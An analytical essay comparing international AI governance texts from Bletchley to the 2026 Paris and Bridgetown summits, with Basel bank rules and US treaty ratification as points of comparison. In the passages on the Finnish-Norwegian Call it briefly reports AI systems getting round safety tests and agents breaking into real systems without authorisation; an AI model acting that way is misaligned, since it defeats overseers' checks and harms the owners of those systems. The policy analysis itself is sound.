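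One result seems to favour non-binding texts. Researchers found larger effects when they measured them at signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations may change behaviour through publicity and contact between officials. A summit that produces only a declaration could provide both.

In von Stein's data, countries were least likely to have restrictions in the year they accepted the IMF's rule, because the IMF generally did not let them sign while they still had restrictions. If governments tend to sign just after improving their behaviour, a treaty will seem most effective at signing even if it has no effect.

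The review doesn't show whether AI needs a treaty. A result of "no measurable effect" may reflect too few good studies, and human rights treaties may look harmful because repressive governments sign them to win praise. The review also did not compare treaties with non-binding texts on the same subject. But it undermines the assumption that making a promise binding is enough to make it work. On this evidence, an AI security treaty without sanctions would be unlikely to work, and adding a transparency rule, the usual compromise, might not help much.

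### Bank capital

Non-binding texts outside AI have had mixed results. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code of practice to discourage rich countries from recruiting too many doctors and nurses from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined its impact in four high-income countries. In interviews both 11 months and four years after adoption, most respondents said the code had brought no significant change to policy or regulation. The study draws on earlier work that lists three things such agreements need: incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise non-compliance, and well-funded groups that press for action.

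The Basel standards for banks had all three to some degree, and are probably the best-known non-binding international text with large effects. In 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of central bankers and bank regulators from a dozen rich countries, agreed how much capital an international bank should hold. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's does. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard in their own rules.

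Under the accord, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Suppose a bank held $100 million in loans to companies, $100 million in home mortgages and $100 million in bonds issued by a rich country's government. The accord counted the company loans in full, the mortgages at half their value and the bonds at zero. The weighted total was therefore $150 million, so the bank needed $12 million in capital, which a regulator could check from the bank's accounts.

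The average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of 10 countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, according to a working party of the committee. Since the average was already above the 8 per cent minimum in 1988, the commitment required nothing new of many banks, and markets were also pushing banks to hold more capital. The working party saw a clearer effect on weaker banks, which seem to have kept more capital than they would have without the minimum.

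The standard worked largely because national regulators license banks and can restrict or close one that falls short. Other countries also had a reason to join. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common approach to capital, and other governments feared that the two would apply it to foreign banks in New York and London, which few large banks could realistically leave. Investors then began to treat the capital minimum as a test of soundness, so a bank with too little capital could expect to pay more to borrow.

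From 2012, the committee also graded how faithfully its members had put its newer standards into law. Several members corrected their rules during the reviews. But a bad grade has less effect on a market that other countries' banks need. In 2014, reviewers rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept most of the provisions they had criticised. The EU, Britain and the United States also missed the January 2023 start date for the last major set of reforms.

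The change in behaviour did not always make banks safer, either. Some banks met the target by moving into assets that the rules treated as low-risk, and many banks that satisfied the standard needed rescuing in 2008. An exact rule on AI could have the same problem if companies learned to pass a particular safety test without making their models safer.

Basel was non-binding only between governments, since the banks had to obey national law. AI policy has taken a small step in this direction. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the companies it covers now have a legal duty to do part of what they promised at Seoul. But each company writes its own framework and can later replace it with a less demanding one. The law took effect in January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported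 the weaker pause commitments that July.

### What seems to matter more than legal form

The arrangements differ mainly in whether anyone could tell that a participant had failed, and in what happened next.

| Arrangement | Clear test | Deadline | Official reviewer | Cost of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Rarely | None | None | None specified | Average score of 53% |
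| Seoul commitments, 2024 | For publishing, but not for content | February 2025 | None | None specified | 12 of 20 companies published |
| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | Standard questions | For the first round | None; the OECD does not audit | None specified | About 20 organisations reported |
| Basel accord, 1988 | 8% of weighted assets | End of 1992 | National bank regulators | Restrictions or closure | Average ratio rose from 9.3% to 11.2% |

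Four cases can't show which feature matters most, especially since Basel had all of them. Precision probably has to come first, because nobody can review a promise to "advance privacy" or penalise a company for breaking it. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit the company. The White House asked some firms to protect model weights even though most of them did not develop models, so their low scores on that question are weak evidence of bad faith.

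Deadlines are easy to add and seem to work, at least for simple tasks. The companies that made commitments at Seoul had one deadline, and the number of frameworks stopped rising soon after it passed. A second deadline, for example for an outside audit of each framework, would have given governments another occasion to ask what the companies had done.

The case for reporting is less certain. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment, but in the treaty review, transparency rules had no measurable effect by themselves. Both could be right, because a report gives a reviewer something to check but changes little if nobody has the job of checking it or if a bad result has no consequences.

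The Seoul commitments did not appoint a reviewer. METR, SaferAI (where Stelling and colleagues work) and the Future of Life Institute have all reviewed the companies on their own initiative, but they use different criteria and work mostly from public documents, and a company can ignore them. The national AI institutes would be better placed because some already have access to models before release. For this to work, the commitments would have to name an institute as the reviewer and allow it to publish what it found, including when a company refused to cooperate.

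Even without treaty fines, a government could penalise a company that broke its commitments by refusing to buy from it. It could also make access to its market depend on a satisfactory review, as American and British regulators could do with foreign banks. How large the penalty needs to be depends on the promise. Embarrassment before a summit was enough to make several companies publish a document, but it is very unlikely to make one of them shelve its best model while its rivals release theirs.

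## Did scope decide who signed? Seven AI texts compared

A voluntary promise can only change the behaviour of governments that make it, so it matters who signs. If broad agendas put governments off, texts that cover many subjects should have lost signatures, especially those of the United States and China. Such texts should have gained signatures if breadth brings countries in. Seven texts from the three years since Bletchley allow a rough check.

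The table compares the seven texts by scope, depth and participation. A text counts as narrow if nearly everything its signatories want done concerns one subject, even if the preamble mentions many others. Depth is harder to rate, so the table gives each text's most demanding item.

| Text | Scope | Most demanding item | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Narrow: risks of frontier AI | Support a research network and meet again | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
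| Seoul leaders' texts, May 2024 | Three themes in the declaration, one in the statement on safety science | An intention to cooperate on testing and build a network | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Broad: six priorities | A "global reflection" and more dialogue | 61 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Broad: seven pillars | Work on "shared understanding" | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes |
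| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Narrow: control of frontier AI | Mandatory testing, which falls on companies | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, 32 and the Commission by November | No | No |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Narrowest: talks, and warnings about incidents | Set up the channel | 2 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Two themes: safety, and capacity in poorer countries | More investment | None listed | Unclear | Unclear |

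### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments set themselves an agenda on frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding of its risks, and each would develop policies to suit its own circumstances. They also resolved to support an international research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration's opening paragraphs mention human rights, bias, privacy, food security, biodiversity and climate, so someone who gave preambles more weight could call the text broad.

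In the boldest passage, the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Notably, the United States and China both endorsed this statement, but it required neither to do anything.

The passages on other subjects may have made the text easier to endorse. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia got an acknowledgement that AI should help to close the development gap, while the plan of action stayed narrow. Mentioning a subject such as biodiversity made agreement little harder, because nobody had to negotiate what to do about it.

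Britain capped attendance at the Bletchley summit, so its 28 countries can't be compared directly with New Delhi's 90. The Bletchley declaration lists the countries represented, all of which appear to have agreed, and New Zealand joined a year later. In Paris, people from more than 100 countries took part and 61 governments signed, so a larger share of the countries present backed Bletchley's narrow text. But that comparison is unfair to Paris, because a host who chooses the guests can leave out governments that might refuse.

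In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion, and a shorter statement on the science of AI safety, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). In the shorter statement, they expressed a "shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They also expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

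Each of those phrases gives governments a way out, but the network of testing institutes still held its first meeting six months later. Of the seven texts, this is the clearest case of weak wording leading to action. The governments probably followed through because they already wanted to do the work, and several had created institutes before the agreement.

In Seoul, the same leaders adopted two texts on the same day, one with three themes and one with a single theme, so scope made no difference to who signed. But the group was small and made up of the United States and its close partners, who were unlikely to split over either text. China took no part in the leaders' session. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a further statement, again without China.

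### Two refusals in Paris

France's statement of February 2025 had six priorities. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, they included narrowing the digital divide between rich and developing countries, avoiding concentration in the AI market, making AI sustainable and shaping its effects on jobs. The signatories also saw a need for a "global reflection" on questions including safety, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. Almost any government could meet a call for reflection, so the text had a wide scope and almost no depth.

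The American and British governments refused to sign, and neither immediately explained exactly why. The American objections that CSIS reported were all to things the text included, such as the passages on diversity and the environment. In his speech at the summit, Vance also attacked "excessive regulation" and criticised cooperation with China, which signed.

The British complaint was partly the reverse. The prime minister's spokesperson at first said only that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". The government also complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security.

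Some people doubted this explanation. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a non-profit, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to any particular passage or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Her suspicion is reasonable, since a government that wanted to follow Washington would have looked for a more respectable reason to give in public. But critics without that motive found the same fault with the statement. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought it failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits.

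If the two objections are taken at face value, France could have met the American one by deleting clauses, but the British one only by adding substance. A short text on cyberattacks and biological weapons might have satisfied both countries, but it would have given many of the 61 signatories little reason to sign.

The rest of the summit's work went ahead despite the refusals. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the statement mattered far less than a new foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition on sustainable AI. Neither required everyone to agree to the statement.

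### New Delhi: the draft and the final text

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, although the declaration was at least as broad as the Paris statement. The drafts do not support the explanation that somebody weakened the text at the last moment to win the US signature.

The Council of the European Union circulated its revised draft on 10 February 2026, and *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reprinted the final text on 21 February. The final text did not add, remove or strengthen any commitment. Each version has fewer than 1,000 words and uses "voluntary" ten times, "take note" six times and "non-binding" three times. The final text removes the blank space for the number of countries and changes "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "we will work to fostering" to "we will work to foster". The other differences are articles, commas and British spellings,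 some of which the newspaper may have introduced.

So the United States had at least ten days to consider a text that already had all its labels, and its endorsement on the Saturday may not have been a change of mind. But the draft that reached Brussels had already been revised, and some government may have insisted on the labels before 10 February. The United States is the obvious candidate, but India, which wanted as many endorsers as possible, could also have added them without being asked.

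The declaration mentions ten initiatives and describes eight of them as "voluntary", including a guidance note that would almost certainly be voluntary without the label. This suggests that the drafters used such labels more out of caution than to inform readers.

The declaration also avoids the vocabulary that Washington disliked in Paris. It does not use the words "inclusive", "diversity", "climate" or "human rights", or mention the United Nations. One pillar covers AI's demand for energy and natural resources, but in terms of efficiency and lower costs. Another covers access to AI, which an American official could welcome as a way to sell chips and data centres. The two texts cover many of the same subjects, so the wording and the lack of any demand seem to have mattered more than the number of themes.

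The first reports listed 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, 88 in total. Bhavsar's article has "88 countries and international organizations" in the text but "88 countries" in the headline, so the headline total includes the two organisations as countries. The totals of 91 and 92 are later counts. The Indian government's list has 90 countries, so four seem to have joined after the first announcement.

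### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway tried a different approach. They published a short appeal about the most capable models and invited other leaders to sign it, without holding a summit. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with recent cases in which AI systems had got round safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It then sets out three requests:

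- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model passes a capability threshold.

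These requests go well beyond the four summit texts. The signatories wanted mandatory testing, while the New Delhi endorsers only recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". An institution able to verify compliance would also be the first of its kind for AI.

But the Call is not very deep, because it is an appeal and its signatories promised very little themselves. They could ask for more than the Bletchley governments did because the main burden would fall on companies, most of them American or Chinese. Mandatory testing was also not new to the EU members on the list, since EU law already obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them.

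The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, reported 21 countries, so either another country had joined or Finland had been counted twice. About half the countries were European, and the others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story.

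Stanciuc listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the large AI countries that had not signed on 22 September. They probably had different reasons. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chaired the G20, so he may have preferred to wait for a text of his own. France was organising a Security Council meeting on the same subject for the next day. Still, the list suggests that governments with more AI companies to regulate were slower to sign, though Canada and Germany are partial exceptions.

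### The US–China incident channel

The leaders of the United States and China reached the narrowest of the seven deals a few days later, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. It consists of talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents.

The two governments announced it in separate statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, while China's State Council used "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, and the State Council said "in" November.

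Nothing in the announcements seems to bind either country. Both governments wrote that they had "agreed" to establish the channel, a word American lawyers reserve for binding texts, but a fact sheet reports on a meeting and is not usually the agreement itself. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the two governments did plan to sign a memorandum of understanding, but on communication between their militaries in a crisis.

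The announcements also give few details. In mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). News reports compared the channel to the nuclear hotline, which makes it sound more advanced than it is. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum with an annex that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end.

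It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed AI during trade talks in the week before the September summit, which may be why both governments wrote of the "next" exchange. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no date and referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service.

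A month later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit, would advance the dialogue.

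Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gave a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

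The exchange took place on time if that conversation counts as the exchange. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had read the White House's wording that way in September. But Bessent's description suggests a session in which officials would compare testing methods, and the reports from Shenzhen do not mention one.

The US-China incident channel seems to be good evidence that a narrow agenda makes agreement easier. The two governments left out chips, the AI subject on which they disagree most. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington had further restricted China's access to them. The two sides probably would not have agreed on a deal that covered both incidents and chips.

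Yet this narrow deal came out of a broad meeting. In Washington the two sides also discussed tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal, chemicals used to make fentanyl, rare earths, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. There is no sign that either side made the AI channel conditional on any of these. But the other subjects were part of the reason the leaders met, and leaders who want a visit to succeed have a reason to agree on whatever they can.

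### Bridgetown

The last of the seven texts came from a one-day summit on AI safety that Barbados and the United Nations held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. UN News had expected about 150 participants, and Xinhua's Chinese service reported more than 250, from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, and asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on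 AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, saw this as a response to the Finnish-Norwegian Call.

The reports list no endorsing states, which is unsurprising because the organisers had planned only calls to action and pledges, with no negotiated outcome. Unlike the summit declarations, which each government could choose whether to sign, this text gave nobody the chance to refuse, so it can't show what governments were willing to accept.

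American attendance is also unconfirmed. Three days before the meeting, UN News expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts. If the diplomat came, that would fit the administration's habit of joining discussions that give no outside body any authority, but it would not mean the United States endorsed the meeting's text.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal in Bridgetown, calling on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica, he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage this alone.

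Guterres's proposal is less binding than the list suggests. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI cannot protect its people. Gill's figures support her argument. He said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

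This combines the same subjects as the trade of testing for computing power, but again no condition ties one to the other. Two speakers did propose conditions of another kind. Mottley thought a buyer should be able to shut off an AI system in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". President Macron of France, in a video message, wanted companies to accept a set of security principles before they could enter a market. Barbados has too few customers to insist on such terms by itself, but a group of countries might be able to.

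### What the comparison suggests

New Delhi's declaration has the widest scope, the most endorsers and the weakest commitments. The Call for Control proposed much stronger commitments, but only about a third as many countries signed it, and neither AI power did. The narrowest deal was between the two AI powers alone. There seems to be a trade-off between stronger commitments and more signatures, but this doesn't show that the number of subjects decided who signed.

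Scope does not predict which texts the United States joined under Trump. Of the two broad texts it faced, his administration refused Paris and endorsed New Delhi. Of the two narrow ones, it stayed out of the Call for Control but joined the incident channel. Under President Biden, the United States joined the texts at both Bletchley and Seoul. Neither administration has faced a text that was both broad and demanding.

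Both rejected texts contain some support for a wider international role in governing AI. The Paris signatories wanted more multilateral cooperation on a list of causes the administration disliked, and the Call's signatories wanted UN members to consider a new institution. By contrast, the New Delhi endorsers stressed "national sovereignty", and the incident channel involves no third party. This difference may explain the administration's decisions, and it fits the speeches American officials made in the same period. But it is an after-the-fact explanation of only four decisions, and several others would fit equally well. The administration may simply have wanted good relations with India in February 2026 and with China in September.

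It is hard to tell from China's record whether scope affected its decisions. China endorsed both broad texts, which fits the idea that breadth attracts countries, but it also endorsed the narrower Bletchley and incident channel texts. It did not join the Seoul leaders, who met without it, or the Call, which mostly Western-aligned governments had started. Who organised each text may have mattered more to China than how many subjects it covered.

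A narrow agenda isn't enough to secure signatures, as Bletchley and the Call for Control show. Both concern frontier AI, but the two powers signed only Bletchley. The Call was more demanding, but it also came three years later, when the United States had a different president. The dangers discussed at Bletchley in 2023 were largely forecasts. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real systems, which made rules seem more urgent to some governments and the technology look more valuable to others.

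### An eighth text

France was the host for two of the texts, so comparing them holds the host constant. It gathered signatures for the second in Paris on 9 November 2026, 21 months after the refusals. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three main commitments, all on the safety of frontier models: a common framework for evaluating them, clearer responsibility for the companies that make them, and early warning of serious incidents.

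Its language is stronger than that of any of the summit declarations. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and an outsider could check whether they do. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. But the text also has plenty of loopholes. For example, developers will support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices".

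Nine governments signed at first: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, although the US government did not. Two weeks later, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the same text. Three days before he spoke, UN News had reported the numbers as 17 and 10.

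The more demanding text attracted far fewer countries than the 2025 statement, which fits the pattern of depth. Neither the United States nor China was among the first nine signatories. Britain said it stayed out of the earlier, broad French text because it had too little on security. That explanation is more believable now that Britain has signed a narrow French text with much more on security. But Britain had a new prime minister by then, so it may have changed its policy rather than followed a consistent one.

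Narrowing the agenda therefore gained Britain's signature but not America's. Dozens of other governments dropped off the list, though most of them may never have had the chance to sign in November, when the text was signed at a ceremony for a few leaders and chief executives rather than at a summit for more than 100 countries.

### What seven cases cannot separate

Seven texts are too few to isolate the effect of scope. Even if the only things that mattered were a text's scope (broad or narrow), whether it was demanding, and which of two presidents was in office, there would be eight combinations to compare. The seven texts cover at most six, because the Biden administration faced only undemanding ones. Hosts, invitations and events also differed.

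A bigger problem is that drafters think about signatures while they write. If Indian officials expected the United States to reject firm language, they had a reason to write "voluntary" ten times before any government objected. The weak wording would then be both a result of seeking US endorsement and a cause of it. Similarly, Finland and Norway could ask for more once they had decided not to wait for either power. The comparison shows which combinations of wording and signatures occurred, but not how many governments India would have lost if it had cut the agenda to one theme and kept everything else the same.

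The comparison also leaves out texts that failed. Hosts rarely publish a draft that nobody would sign, so negotiators may have privately abandoned a broad and demanding text at any of these meetings. If that happened several times, the published texts make broad agendas look less harmful to consensus than they are.

A better test would put two equally demanding texts of different scope before the same governments at the same meeting. Seoul came closest, but the group was too friendly for the result to show much. Burnham could try it when Britain chairs the G20, whose members include both AI powers, India and several of the developing countries that want access to computing power. He could ask the members to accept incident reporting alone and, separately, incident reporting with help for countries that lack the means to do it.

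## Would the agreements be binding if the United States supported them?

Even if the G20's members accepted incident reporting, they would probably do so in another political statement. One explanation is that the US government rejects international rules, and a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States. The other is that even if the US government dropped its opposition, the US Senate, China, and other reluctant governments with AI companies or armies to protect would still be obstacles.

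Both explanations can be partly right. Suppose a treaty needs approval from the American president, Congress and China. The president's opposition would be enough to stop it. But if a new president favoured it, and Congress and China were each as likely to accept as to refuse, it would still have only a one in four chance of succeeding. These numbers are invented, and Congress's and China's decisions aren't independent, because China might be more willing to accept limits that Washington had already accepted.

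The record before 2025 favours the second explanation. President Biden's administration wanted international cooperation on AI, but the Bletchley and Seoul texts it endorsed were non-binding. Its own 2023 declaration on military uses of AI, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed, was also non-binding. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was very narrow and both governments had little obvious reason to break it, but they announced it after a meeting instead of making it a binding agreement.

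But nobody proposed a treaty at Bletchley or Seoul, so the United States never had to accept or refuse one there. Its officials may have thought in 2023 that it was too early to know what a treaty should require. A better test is a negotiation in which other governments did want binding duties.

### The treaty Washington signed

The Council of Europe's convention on AI came out of such a negotiation, which finished in 2024 after about two years. All 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

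Each party must ensure that AI use is consistent with its existing human rights duties and does not undermine democratic institutions such as courts and elections. It must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to seek a remedy. Governments must also assess risks throughout a system's life and consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or ban, though they don't have to impose one.

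These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party may choose between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It has to declare its choice and may change it later. A government therefore has to address the risks from private AI, but it has considerable freedom in how it does so.

The convention also has large exceptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still covers them. It excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore do little about the training of a dangerous model inside a company's data centre, which is what supporters of a frontier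 AI treaty worry about most.

Governments must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No court can rule on complaints, and the convention provides for no sanctions. On the scales that Abbott and colleagues proposed, the convention is high on obligation but fairly low on precision and delegation.

The US government supported the treaty but also helped to weaken the part that mattered most to American companies. Journalists who followed the talks reported that American negotiators wanted the convention to cover only public bodies, with each country free to decide whether to include companies. Britain, Canada and Japan reportedly sympathised, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. The choice between rules and "other appropriate measures" is a compromise between these positions.

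The United States was not responsible for every exception. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excluded national defence from the organisation's work. European governments also wanted to keep control over national security, and they wrote a similar exclusion into the EU's AI Act. A convention negotiated without the United States might have had stronger rules for companies, but it would almost certainly still have had exceptions for defence and national security.

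Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that joined the first ten signatories in 2025. The convention enters into force at least three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. EU governments have left the signing to the EU itself, so its ratification would count as one, not 27, and would not count towards the three. The convention was not in force at the end of 2025, but ratifications in 2026 could have changed that. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the current list.

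Ratification is slow even when nobody objects much. European governments took more than a year over a treaty that they had written and that requires fairly little of them, and American hostility can't explain that delay.

The convention also restricts which countries can join. Countries that took part in the negotiations may sign it, but any other country, including China, must wait until it is in force and then be invited with the consent of every party.

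### Two thirds of the Senate

Biden signed the convention four months before he left office and did not send it to the Senate. If he had, 34 of the 100 senators could have blocked it, because treaties need a two-thirds vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both.

The vote on the UN convention on disability rights shows how hard it can be to get the Senate to approve a treaty. Much of the convention followed the approach of the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the Obama administration said that joining would require no new legislation. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate who had been badly wounded in the Second World War, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. Opponents argued that it threatened American sovereignty and parents' right to educate their children at home. In December 2012, 61 senators voted for it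 and 38 against, which left it five votes short of the two thirds it needed.

Presidents of both parties have signed major treaties that the United States never ratified.

| Treaty | US signature | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on discrimination against women | 1980 | No vote by the full Senate |
| Basel Convention on hazardous waste | 1990 | The Senate approved it in 1992, but Congress never passed the law needed to carry it out |
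| Convention on Biological Diversity | 1993 | No vote by the full Senate |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1995 | No president sent it to the Senate |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | The Senate rejected it in 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1998 | No president sent it to the Senate |
| Convention on disability rights | 2009 | It failed in the Senate in 2012 |

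The Senate does approve some treaties. It approved the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, after President Obama promised large sums to modernise the weapons the United States would keep. In 2022 it approved the amendment that added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27, with strong support from American manufacturers that sold the substitutes. An AI treaty might pass if sceptical senators were offered something similar in return, or if the industry wanted it, but the industry is currently divided.

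Presidents can also avoid the two-thirds rule by making an "executive agreement", either on their own authority or with Congress's approval through an ordinary law. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury, on its own authority in 2013 because existing American law let it carry out the terms. In 1972, Congress passed a law approving the SALT I interim agreement, which capped American and Soviet long-range missile launchers.

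The first method would probably be enough for the American government to promise to warn other governments about serious AI incidents it knew of. It would not be enough for foreign inspections of private data centres or limits on what companies may train, unless Congress had already passed a law giving the president such powers. A new law needs majorities in both chambers and, in practice, usually 60 senators to end debate, which is easier than getting 67 but still hard.

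Avoiding a Senate vote can also weaken the agreement. In December 2015, negotiators in Paris were about to adopt the UN climate agreement when American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" set emissions targets for their whole economies. A binding target might have needed the Senate's approval, which Obama had no hope of getting. The American delegation said it could not accept the word, and the organisers changed it to "should" as a technical correction. Obama then joined the agreement without the Senate's approval.

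The US government at the time had worked for years to get that agreement and still insisted that its main promise be non-binding. A president who wanted an AI treaty would have the same reason to ask for "should", and other governments would have the same reason to accept it.

### One subject and 128 vetoes

Talks on autonomous weapons are the closest thing to a test of what happens when most governments want a treaty on AI. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The talks have a much narrower agenda than any AI summit, but the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, and they last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

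On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly called for the talks to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

This vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, taken midway through the November conference. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) more cautiously describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. At least 30 of the 128 parties were not on the list, so the United States was one of many governments that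 had not come out for a treaty.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol in 2027. The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee had suggested taking until 2028. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, as Jurist reports.

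*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so it isn't neutral, though news agencies reported the same outcome. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol".

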